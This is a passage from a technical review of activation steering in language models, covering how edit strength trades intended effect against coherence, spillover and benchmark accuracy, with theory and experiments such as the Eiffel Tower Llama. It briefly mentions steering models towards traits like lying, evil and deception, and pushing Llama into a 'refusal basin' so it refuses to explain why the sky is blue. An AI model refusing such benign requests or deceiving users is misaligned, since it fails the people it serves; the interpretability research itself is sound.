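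The lens methods had an advantage in this test because they directly raise the score of a word such as "yoga", and efficacy was measured by whether that word appeared. When applied too strongly, they produced strings of "Yoga", while a steering vector produced "initially initially initially". Both outputs are useless, but only the strings of "Yoga" count as a success. Bhalla and colleagues also tried broader concepts (religion, gendered language and French), and no editing method did consistently well on them.

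Sprejer and colleagues added benchmark accuracy as a third measure. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which turns a request such as "be funny" into edits of several autoencoder features. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|--|--|--|--|
| 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
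| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. On the larger model, though, prompting preserved accuracy but raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. They tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so their data don't show whether a weaker edit would have kept some of the effect with less damage.

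Sprejer and colleagues' results show that coherence is a poor substitute for accuracy. Across individual answers, the correlation between the two was about 0.30 on both models, so coherence accounted for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Even this may overstate the link, because they marked an answer wrong if the model did not put it in the required format, and such failures were common in incoherent responses. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both lost knowledge and formatting failures.

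### General breakdown and selective spillover

An edit can have two kinds of side effects, which need different tests. In a general breakdown, the model gets worse at nearly everything, regardless of which concept was edited. In selective spillover, the edit changes a few related concepts but leaves other outputs intact. Fluency ratings and broad benchmarks can detect a breakdown, but only a test of the affected concepts will detect spillover.

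In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic researchers steered 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was roughly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical questions. The researchers called the range from −5 to 5 the "sweet spot".

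They then measured bias within the sweet spot, using the BBQ question set. The 13% rise in age bias from the "gender bias awareness" feature occurred in this range, so staying within it preserved exam accuracy but did not prevent age bias from rising. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 had the welcome side effect of cutting age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. A feature for neutrality also reduced bias but slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ.

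The sample outputs show another kind of damage, in which the model stops following the prompt. Durmus et al. (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering the gender bias feature. At a steering strength of 0, it offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about women in elementary teaching. The last answer is still mostly grammatical, so a test of grammar alone could miss the problem.

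Anthropic's researchers list several limitations of their experiment. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so the results fluctuated visibly even around a strength of 0, and this noise could hide small effects. They chose the range from −20 to 20 arbitrarily and tested only nine strengths, so they could locate the edges of the sweet spot only roughly. They tested 29 features out of millions, and only on multiple-choice questions. They also applied the edit to the user's question, so it may have changed how the model processed the question as well as how it answered.

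Image classifiers show the same pattern. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) edited a ten-class image classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder. Suppressing a feature that responded to towers lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped. It hardly affected accuracy on churches, which the classifier can also recognise by other parts, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. These changes would partly cancel in an average over all classes, so the evaluator has to report each class separately. Flovik's main method changes the final layer's weights, but an activation edit with the same features performed similarly at suppressing a whole class.

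In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) set up a controlled case of spillover. They stamped a date on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use the stamp as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest. After training, they removed the "timestamp" concept from the activations. They measured efficacy by the classifier's accuracy on a set of photographs that all had stamps, and collateral damage by its accuracy on a set with no stamps or boxes. Using the ordinary concept vector for the removal improved accuracy slightly on the stamped set but greatly reduced it on the clean set. A vector trained to be at right angles to the other concepts performed well on both.

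The geometry explains why the angle matters. Let v be the edited direction and u the direction of another concept, both of length 1. After the edit, the reading along u is

(h + αv) · u = h · u + α cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3, an α of 10 shifts the other concept by 3. Spillover of this kind begins with the smallest dose and grows in proportion to it, so it may be present long before any general breakdown. Making the vectors perpendicular removes the shift at the edited layer, though later layers can still mix the concepts. It also has a cost. When Erogullari and colleagues put too much weight on right angles, the vectors became much worse at detecting their own concepts.

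Research on erasing concepts from image generators supports the same conclusion. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes methods that remove "horse" thoroughly but also spoil images of donkeys and zebras. The damage depends on how strong the erasure is and how closely the concepts are connected. With methods that avoid this damage, prompts that describe a horse's usual surroundings can still produce a horse.

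### When a change in another concept is not damage

When concepts depend on each other, a change in a non-target concept may be correct. For example, an edit that makes the subject of a sentence plural should also change the verb. But an edit that adds a necktie to a portrait should not add a moustache. Erogullari and colleagues found that the ordinary necktie vector did, because both are common in photographs of men.

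When Braun and colleagues steered Qwen 32B towards toxic summaries, sentiment became more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment did not noticeably increase toxicity. They consider this natural, since toxic text is usually negative while negative text need not be toxic. A simple overlap between the two vectors explains the one-way effect less well, because the cosine in the formula is the same in both directions. But safety training makes toxic text hard to produce, so it could block the effect of sentiment on toxicity even if the vectors overlapped.

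Comparing an edit with a prompt helps separate dependence from spillover. Braun and colleagues found that prompting for toxic summaries, without editing the activations, also made sentiment more negative. At least part of the change in sentiment therefore comes with toxic text itself. An evaluator could compare a prompt and an edit that raise toxicity equally, and count only the edit's additional change in sentiment as a side effect.

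This comparison does not show whether the remaining change is desirable. In the appendix to Anthropic's study, prompts that expressed different views on abortion moved the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. Political opinions tend to go together, but someone changing a model's answers on abortion may want its answers on immigration to stay the same. The evaluator can't determine which changes are acceptable from the activations or benchmark scores, and so has to decide before running the sweep.

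## Why the effect rises, peaks and collapses

As an edit gets stronger, the intended effect grows and then levels off or falls, while the damage starts small and accelerates. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives much of this shape from how an added vector reweights next-token probabilities. Other researchers attribute the damage to activations that leave the region the network normally uses. The two explanations are compatible, but they predict damage on different prompts.

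### How an edit reweights the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues study a model simple enough to solve exactly. Every token belongs to one concept, every prompt contains tokens of a single concept, and a token is more likely after prompts of its own concept than after other prompts. The network converts a prompt into a vector h and multiplies h by a matrix to get the logits, with no further layers. It has learned its training data perfectly, so its probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words.

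The steering vector v is a difference of means. Because the logits depend linearly on h, adding αv raises the logit of each token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that cancels out. Here

M(z) = mean of ln p(z) after concept prompts − mean of ln p(z) after other prompts

A token that is typically 7.4 times as likely after concept prompts has an M of 2, and one that is 20 times as likely has an M of 3. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. Converting the logits back to probabilities gives

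p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / D(α)

where p(z) is the probability before the edit and D(α) is the sum of all the numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A positive M does not guarantee that a token gains, because all tokens compete for the same total. The derivative is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average of M under the edited probabilities. A token gains only while its own M exceeds this average. But the average rises too, at a rate equal to the variance of M under the edited probabilities, and it approaches the largest M in the vocabulary. Along the way it overtakes nearly every token. Each token it overtakes has a single peak, at the α where the average equals its M, and declines from then on. Only the tokens with the largest M keep growing.

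Suppose a model steered towards joy can continue "She felt" with one of three words: "tired" (M = 0), "happy" (M = 2) or "ecstatic" (M = 3).

| α | "tired" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Average M | Both joyful words |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 2.23 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.86 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at 0.52 when α ≈ 1.73, where the average M is exactly 2. Beyond that point, a stronger push towards joy makes "happy" less likely.

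Tokens outside the concept have a lower M than the concept's own tokens, so their probabilities always peak at a lower α. Over some range of α, their probabilities are therefore falling while those of most concept tokens are still rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues consider this range a sweet spot, provided that probability has not yet concentrated on a few tokens.

The location of the peak depends on the prompt. If the same three words started at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, perhaps because the story was already cheerful, "happy" would peak at α ≈ 0.37. A strength that suits the first prompt would be far too high for the second, which is a reason to adapt α to the input.

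### Why the concept as a whole does not fall

Let F be the total probability of the concept's tokens. Adding up their derivatives gives

dF/dα = F(1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

If the difference between the two averages is constant, this equation gives the logistic curve, the standard S-shape. F grows slowly near 0, fastest around the middle and slowly again near 1. In the simplified model the difference varies with α but is always positive, so the curve may be lopsided but never turns down.

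In the example, the joyful words together gain only 9 percentage points between α = 2 and α = 4, but "ecstatic" alone goes from 41% to 86%. A model sampling from these probabilities would write "ecstatic" again and again. The theory therefore predicts a peak for single words but not for the concept. An evaluator who counts any mention of joy should see a plateau, while one who also requires sensible sentences should see a rise and a fall, as Braun and colleagues did with simplicity.

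### How damage grows from zero

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by the increase in cross-entropy. For one prompt, the formula for p_α gives

increase = ln D(α) − α · M̄(0)

The slope of this curve is M̄(α) − M̄(0), which is zero at α = 0, and the slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of M. For small α, then,

increase ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

with the variance taken before the edit. Over many prompts, the law uses the average of their variances, weighted by how often each prompt occurs.

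In the example the variance is 0.41, so the law predicts an increase of 0.0020 at α = 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.0022. At α = 1 it predicts 0.20, but the exact value is 0.36, and at α = 2 it predicts 0.81, but the exact value is 1.87. The approximation fails at larger α because the variance changes as the edit moves probability between tokens. By α = 1 the variance has more than tripled, to 1.33.

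Near zero, doubling the edit strength α roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the damage. An α of 0.1 raises the probability of a joyful word by 2.1 percentage points with damage of 0.0022, and an α of 0.2 raises it by 4.5 points with damage of 0.0092. A weak enough edit therefore always does little damage relative to its effect, which is a theoretical reason to expect a useful range. However, this quadratic growth applies only to damage measured as average prediction quality. Even the weakest edit can still shift a related concept in direct proportion to α, because the two concepts' vectors overlap.

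### Why a very strong edit makes the model forget the prompt

In the simplified model, damage grows without limit. Cross-entropy in the example is up by 6.7 at α = 4 and keeps rising almost linearly. In real transformers the damage levels off because normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block of computation and again before the output.

After an edit, the residual stream that reaches the output is

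h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything the later layers add. Each of those layers works on a rescaled input, so R(α) stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. The edit αv has no such bound. Once it is much longer than the other two terms, rescaling the sum shrinks them to almost nothing, and the logits approach those that the model would compute from v alone.

Suppose h and R(α) together have a length of 20 and lie at right angles to v, which has length 1. After rescaling, their combined length is 71% of the final vector's length at α = 20, 10% at α = 200 and 1% at α = 2,000. By then the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities for an arithmetic problem as for a poem. Its predictions cannot get much worse, because they no longer depend on anything the edit could still disrupt. An evaluator can compute this limiting output in advance by passing v alone through the final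 normalisation and the output matrix.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar limit while exploring activation space. They found that in models that also normalise what each block adds, a block does little more than add a constant to an activation with a very large norm.

### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They computed each concept's vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that did not, and added the vector at every position of the prompt.

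As α increased from 0 to 200, most of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200 peaked in probability along the way, and a few grew more likely throughout. These tokens usually fit the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, or "murderous" and "deadly" for evil. They fit less well when the edit was at an early layer. The pattern also appeared with only ten texts of each kind.

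The theory was less accurate about which tokens dominate at high strength. They should be those with the largest M, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that this generally holds only for edits at the last layer. When the edit is at an intermediate layer, later layers transform it before it reaches the output, and the simplified model leaves out these later layers.

The S-shape had the most exceptions. At each strength, the models generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence, so it could not detect a loss of coherence. Most curves were S-shaped, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the prediction only partially verified, "more often true than false". Curves were erratic for early layers, less consistent on Llama 2 and less clean for harder concepts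 such as lying. In some cases, the most likely token at a range of strengths was a full stop or a dash, and the text degenerated without mentioning the concept.

Another exception came partly from how the judge scored outputs. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early outputs contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A new judging prompt, with examples of sadness and gibberish that should not count, removed most of the early spike. The correction is plausible, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues made it after seeing a curve that contradicted their theorem. A fairer test would also apply the stricter prompt to the curves that fit the theorem.

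The predictions about damage matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy in every model was U-shaped around zero strength and flattened at large positive or negative strengths.

### Does steering always make a model worse?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This is true almost by definition in their model, because the network's probabilities match the data exactly and its cross-entropy is therefore already as low as possible. Any change to those probabilities must raise the cross-entropy, whether it comes from a steering vector, random noise or a bug. The theorem is useful mainly because it gives the size of the increase.

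When the model doesn't fit the data perfectly, the slope of the loss at α = 0 is the average M under the model's own probabilities minus the average M in the data. Suppose the true frequencies of "tired", "happy" and "ecstatic" are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while the model's probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The average M is 0.45 in the data and 0.21 in the model, so the slope is −0.24 and a weak edit towards joy improves the predictions. The loss is lowest near α = 0.4, about 0.055 below its starting value, and stays below that value until α ≈ 0.76. If the model overestimated the joyful words, a weak edit away from joy would help. Small edits along v do harm in both directions only when the two averages are equal.

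The U-shaped curves on web text are good evidence that this slope is close to zero for the kind of text that models learn from. They are much weaker evidence about the slope on a specific task that the model does badly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also ran MMLU and found that accuracy fell as α rose, but they report this only for the concept of evil, which would not be expected to improve exam answers. By contrast, steering with Anthropic's feature for multiple perspectives reduced bias scores within the sweet spot. Scores on single benchmarks can therefore improve, so an evaluator should start the sweep at low strengths instead of assuming that zero is best.

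### Leaving the region of normal activations

The other explanation for damage is that a strong push can move h outside the range of activations on which the layers above the edit were trained. Those activations come from real text and occupy a small part of activation space, often called the activation manifold. Outside it, the layers' output may be meaningless. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among several hypotheses for why steering sometimes degrades a model.

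*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a randomly chosen steering vector moves activations off the natural manifold with probability 1, but leaving the manifold does not by itself imply damage. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost any shift will miss all of them. The theorem would therefore cover a tiny push that leaves the output unchanged as well as one that destroys it. If unfamiliar activations cause collapse, the collapse must depend on how far or in which direction the activations have moved.

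Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, include the distance in a formula. They wrote pairs of answers to each question, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite, and computed two quantities on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, intended to measure whether the model can still give a valid answer. As strength increased, preference rose linearly at first, then gradually flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions before levelling off.

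Xu and colleagues explain both curves with a "validity" factor that shrinks as the activation moves away from the manifold:

validity = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−k)

Here m is the strength, m₀ is the strength at which the edited activation lies on the manifold, and L and k set how fast validity decays. Positive and negative strengths have separate constants. Utility depends on m only through the validity factor, and preference is a linear function of m multiplied by that factor. For edits that add a vector, the fitted formulas accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in the measured curves.

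A close fit is weaker evidence than it appears. Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to the manifold. They assumed it grows with strength and estimated m₀, L and k from the same curves they wanted to explain. The formula for preference has nine constants, enough to fit many smooth curves. Their measure of utility may also count some of the intended effect as damage, because a steered model that praises a restaurant in different words assigns less probability to the prepared answer.

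Normalisation alone could also bend and flatten the preference curve. In the earlier example, where the component at right angles to v has length 20, the component of the rescaled activation along v is α/√(400 + α²). It equals 0.24 at α = 5, 0.45 at 10, 0.71 at 20 and 0.89 at 40. It therefore rises almost linearly at first, then bends and levels off, even though the calculation doesn't involve a manifold.

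The explanations differ more clearly in their predictions about which prompts an edit will harm. If reweighting causes the damage, an edit harms performance on a prompt only when the plausible next tokens differ in M. A push towards joy, for example, should hardly affect which digit completes a sum. If unfamiliar activations cause the damage, a strong enough push harms performance on every prompt, whatever the concept. Anthropic's 29 features all sharply reduced exam accuracy outside about the same range of strengths. This is hard to explain by reweighting alone, but it doesn't establish the manifold explanation, because the large-strength limit also predicts failure on every prompt.

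### Flat regions that end in abrupt changes

More direct evidence comes from moving an activation in small steps and recording how the output changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". They replaced the activation after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' activations, shifting the blend from one prompt to the other in 50 steps. The output barely changed at first, changed sharply near the middle, and then barely changed again.

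Prompts with similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave a nearly straight line instead. Untrained models gave a nearly straight line for all prompts. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, though Janiak and colleagues note that Gemma was an exception.

The flat stretches arise in the feedforward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) repeated the blending experiment on GPT-2 Large while holding the output of some components fixed. Holding the feedforward blocks' output fixed eliminated the flat stretches, while doing the same for attention, which moves information between tokens, had little effect. The flat stretches remained in a version of the model without normalisation. Each additional layer between the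 edit and the measurement made them flatter and the jump steeper.

A flat region would explain why a weak edit does nothing, and its edge would explain why a slightly stronger edit can suddenly have an effect. The smooth formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no flat region or edge. A threshold is most likely for edits in early layers, because more layers remain to sharpen the jump than in the middle of the network, where evaluators usually steer. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother curve when they edited after the seventh layer instead of the first, and Xu and colleagues found a straight-line response at small strengths in middle layers.

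These blending experiments also begin and end at activations that real prompts produced, so they do not test what happens when an edit pushes past the normal region. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) comes closer, because it perturbed real activations, random ones and artificial ones assembled from autoencoder features. The model was least sensitive to small perturbations around real activations. An activation that an edit has already made unnatural may therefore be more sensitive to a further push, which would help explain why damage accelerates.

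The protection also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned early-layer activations towards concepts such as wealth or gender, keeping the activations' length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response near the output crossed a threshold. In six models, a turn towards a single concept reached the threshold at a smaller angle than a turn towards a mixture of two concepts. Random directions showed no such difference. For two equally sensitive concepts, the average fit implies that an even mixture needs a turn only about 6% larger. They interpret the difference as a sign that networks suppress noise while letting real features through, but note that the network may simply be returning slightly displaced activations to the manifold.

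Finlayson and colleagues connect these regions to steering. They describe activation space as a cluster of basins, regions towards which the layers pull nearby activations. Artificial activations injected into Llama became more like natural ones as they passed through more layers. In Llama 3 8B, refusals and compliant answers occupied different basins. Pushing only the first token of the answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

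On this account, an edit can fall short of the intended basin or overshoot it, and the right strength varies from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. They computed the steering vector from Wikipedia articles and tested it on 10,000 tokens of other web text. Some outputs, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

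| Choice of strength | Chinese tokens | Non-Chinese tokens |
|--|--|--|
| Raw difference of means | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength on Wikipedia | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Aimed at the nearby basin for each token | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Tuning one fixed strength achieved most of the improvement. Aiming at the basin raised the share of Chinese tokens by about another three percentage points, without tuning on outputs. The experiment is good evidence that one strength cannot suit every input. But Finlayson and colleagues scored only the language of the next token, so their results don't show whether text becomes incoherent when an activation lands outside every basin.

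## How wide the useful range is in experiments

Reweighting and normalisation help explain why a useful range should exist, but not how wide it is. People who steer language models often describe a narrow useful range just below the strength at which the text collapses. Experiments support this for some concepts and prompts but not for all, and the measured width also depends on how the evaluator defines it.

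### Defining the width

Let α_low be the lowest strength that produces a stated minimum effect, and α_high the highest strength that keeps the damage within a stated limit. Then

width = α_high / α_low

With a width of 2, an evaluator can double the lowest effective strength before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the width is below 1, the damage becomes unacceptable before the edit has the minimum required effect, so no strength works. This ratio resembles a drug's margin of safety. For a given edit, the width is the same whether strength is measured in raw coefficients, multiples of the largest activation or fractions of the norm, but it changes if strength is measured as an angle.

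Changing either standard changes the width. In the simplification test by Braun and colleagues, strengths of 0.5 and 1 both scored at least 0.9 for simplicity and for fluency, so the width was at least a factor of 2. Accepting a fluency of 0.6 adds a strength of 1.5 and raises the width to at least a factor of 3. The range could be wider still because Braun and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 0.5, where the edit may already have worked. Anthropic's sweet spot for Claude 3 Sonnet, from −5 to 5, has no width in this sense because it has an upper limit based on exam accuracy but no lower limit based on a minimum effect.

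### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a public demo of its model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified. Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce it in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, using an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a sparse autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower. The feature is in layer 15 of 32, and its largest activation in the training data was 4.77. Louapre added the feature's direction at strengths from 0 to about 14 and generated answers to 50 instructions. Another language model, GPT-OSS, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency.

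Below a strength of 5, the answers were almost the same as without the edit. Between 5 and 10, they mentioned the Eiffel Tower more often, but instruction following and fluency fell. Most of this change came abruptly between 7 and 9, about half the typical activation norm of roughly 15 at that layer. Above 10, the answers stopped mentioning the tower and became strings of repeated letters.

To choose one strength, Louapre used the harmonic mean of the three scores, as Wu and colleagues did in AXBENCH. This mean is zero whenever any score is zero. An ordinary average would have favoured the unedited model, which scores close to 2 on two of the three criteria. The harmonic mean was noisy but highest at a strength near 8.5, where the 50 answers averaged about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for fluency.

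The width of this range, measured as the ratio of its upper end to its lower end, depends heavily on the standard. If any rise in the concept score counts as an effect, and the range ends only where the tower starts to disappear, it runs from 5 to 10, a width of 2. If the evaluator requires a concept score of at least 0.75 and a fluency of at least 1.0, the range shrinks to a small region around 8.5, with a width of about 1.

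On a larger set of 400 prompts, the same strength scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score was 0.44, while instructing the unedited model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer gave 1.67.

The combined score averages only 0.44, while an answer with exactly the three average scores would get 1.0, because Louapre calculates the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging. An answer with no zeros on the three criteria gets at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44% of answers avoided a zero. The rest, at least 56%, failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency, even at the best strength.

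The useful strength can depend on the prompt. When a user asked "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect beyond a possible hint of French food and culture, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Neither strength suits both prompts. A value in between might, but only if the edit starts to affect the business answer at a lower strength than the one that turns the other answer into gibberish.

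The result also depends on how the edit is applied. Louapre kept the value at 8.5 but clamped the feature instead of adding to it. The tower appeared more often, with no loss of fluency or instruction following, so clamping worked better than addition here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' tests. Louapre suggests that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the concept, but did not test this.

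Louapre then halved the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. Fluency improved, and the concept score did not fall. Louapre made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The penalty also makes collapse harder to detect. In the earlier sweep, the repetition rate correlated with fluency at −0.90, but a penalty lowers repetition whether or not the text makes sense.

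Editing two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in several layers, improved the combined score only slightly. Louapre reports in the conclusions that about 20% of prompts had at least one zero, presumably with the improved settings.

A strength of 8.5 is 1.8 times the feature's largest natural activation. Anthropic set its Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, which would be about 48 here, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain the difference. It may come partly from measuring strength in multiples of the maximum activation. This feature's maximum is about a third of the activation norm, so ten times the maximum is more than three times the norm. For a feature whose maximum is a twentieth of the norm, ten times the maximum would be only half the norm.

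OpenAI's researchers arrived at a similar fraction of the norm for autoencoder features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls 0.4 of the typical activation scale a good compromise for most of the features they steered. They still tuned the 40 most relevant features individually, trying strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and keeping the highest one that produced at most 10% incoherent answers.

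### The same shape across many concepts

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested how far such results generalise. They generated 1.4 million edited answers to 50 prompts, covering 150 concepts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They used difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe directions at 18. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

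On every model and with both methods, under-steering fell steadily with strength, over-steering rose steadily, and success rose and then fell. The location and width of the successful range differed greatly between concepts. Some concepts went from no effect to collapse within a small change in α, while others had a much broader range. The range also varied between prompts, but less than between concepts.

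Across the full sweeps, only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. Rates were lowest for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, at 7% to 15%, and higher for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, at 13% to 30%. These percentages do not measure the width of the useful range, because adding strengths that don't work to a sweep would lower them.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same rise and fall on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered layer 15 towards 50 behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated trait expression, coherence and relevance from 0 to 100. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient increased, approaching zero at the largest values. In these data, stronger trait expression always came with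 some loss of quality, so a useful range exists only if some loss is acceptable.

The type of trait also mattered. In the sweep, personas such as pirates and vegans and style cues such as double spacing reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and declined earlier. Steering towards public figures such as Marie Curie worked worst and damaged quality early.

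A second comparison in the same paper ranks the types differently, with averages of 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas. Bas and Novak do not reconcile the two rankings. The high peaks for style cues are also hard to reconcile with the low success rates that Fan and colleagues found for surface features. Public figures came last in both of Bas and Novak's rankings, but the evidence does not show which other traits tolerate strong edits.

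The number of examples used to compute a vector can also shift the useful range. For the vegan persona, vectors from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and collapsed later. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector. But the difference between the two groups of activations also shrank as they added examples, and they do not mention rescaling the vectors. If they did not rescale them, the same coefficient changed the activations less, so α_low and α_high may both have risen, leaving the width of the range unchanged.

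A tutoring experiment gives a more precise estimate. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint, giving feedback or inviting the student to reflect. They trained a vector for each move at 12 layers and edited all 12 at once. Judge models checked whether each reply made the intended move and whether it was relevant and fluent. Across 60 conversations, the intended move was generally most frequent at strengths between 1 and 2. Relevance and fluency stayed near their unedited levels at moderate strengths but dropped sharply above 2.

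The useful range on these average curves therefore has a width of about 2, but individual moves differ. Feedback succeeded in 48% of replies at a strength of 1 and 72% at 1.5. When Fawzi and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base version of the model, which has no chat training, hints worked better at 1 and invitations to reflect worked better at 2.5. At 2.5, above the limit on the average curve, 99% of the reflective replies were relevant and all were fluent.

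A useful range with a width of 2 can be enough in practice. Fawzi and colleagues gave 30 teachers sliders that stopped at a strength of 1.5, and 22 of the teachers preferred the conversation they had steered over an unsteered one.

Sometimes an edit works best at strengths that already reduce coherence. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers prose between calm and storm, and tests strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 of the norm at 28 layers. The edit was most effective in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, where coherence was already falling. It also moved calm prose towards storm more easily than stormy prose towards calm, so the two directions need separate ranges.

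### When the effect does not fall before the text collapses

Some effects keep growing while the text remains usable. In Bas and Novak's sweep, a minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference of means, often improved with strength in tests of truthfulness and answer quality. But the tests covered only a strength of 1 and a narrow band for each model, such as 4 to 6 on Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 16 on Qwen2.5-7B, so performance could decline above that band. The useful range also depends on the layer. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which steers the output language, quality stayed stable at high strengths in late layers.

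bamdad, in *Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post about a small independent test, compares Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. The test used one vector per concept and model, and crude measures such as a word-based score for formality. On Qwen, formality peaked at 0.04 to 0.055 of the activation norm and then fell as the text degenerated. On Llama, it kept rising up to 0.197, the last strength at which the text was coherent. These values are far below half the norm, so Louapre's figure is at best a starting point for other vectors.

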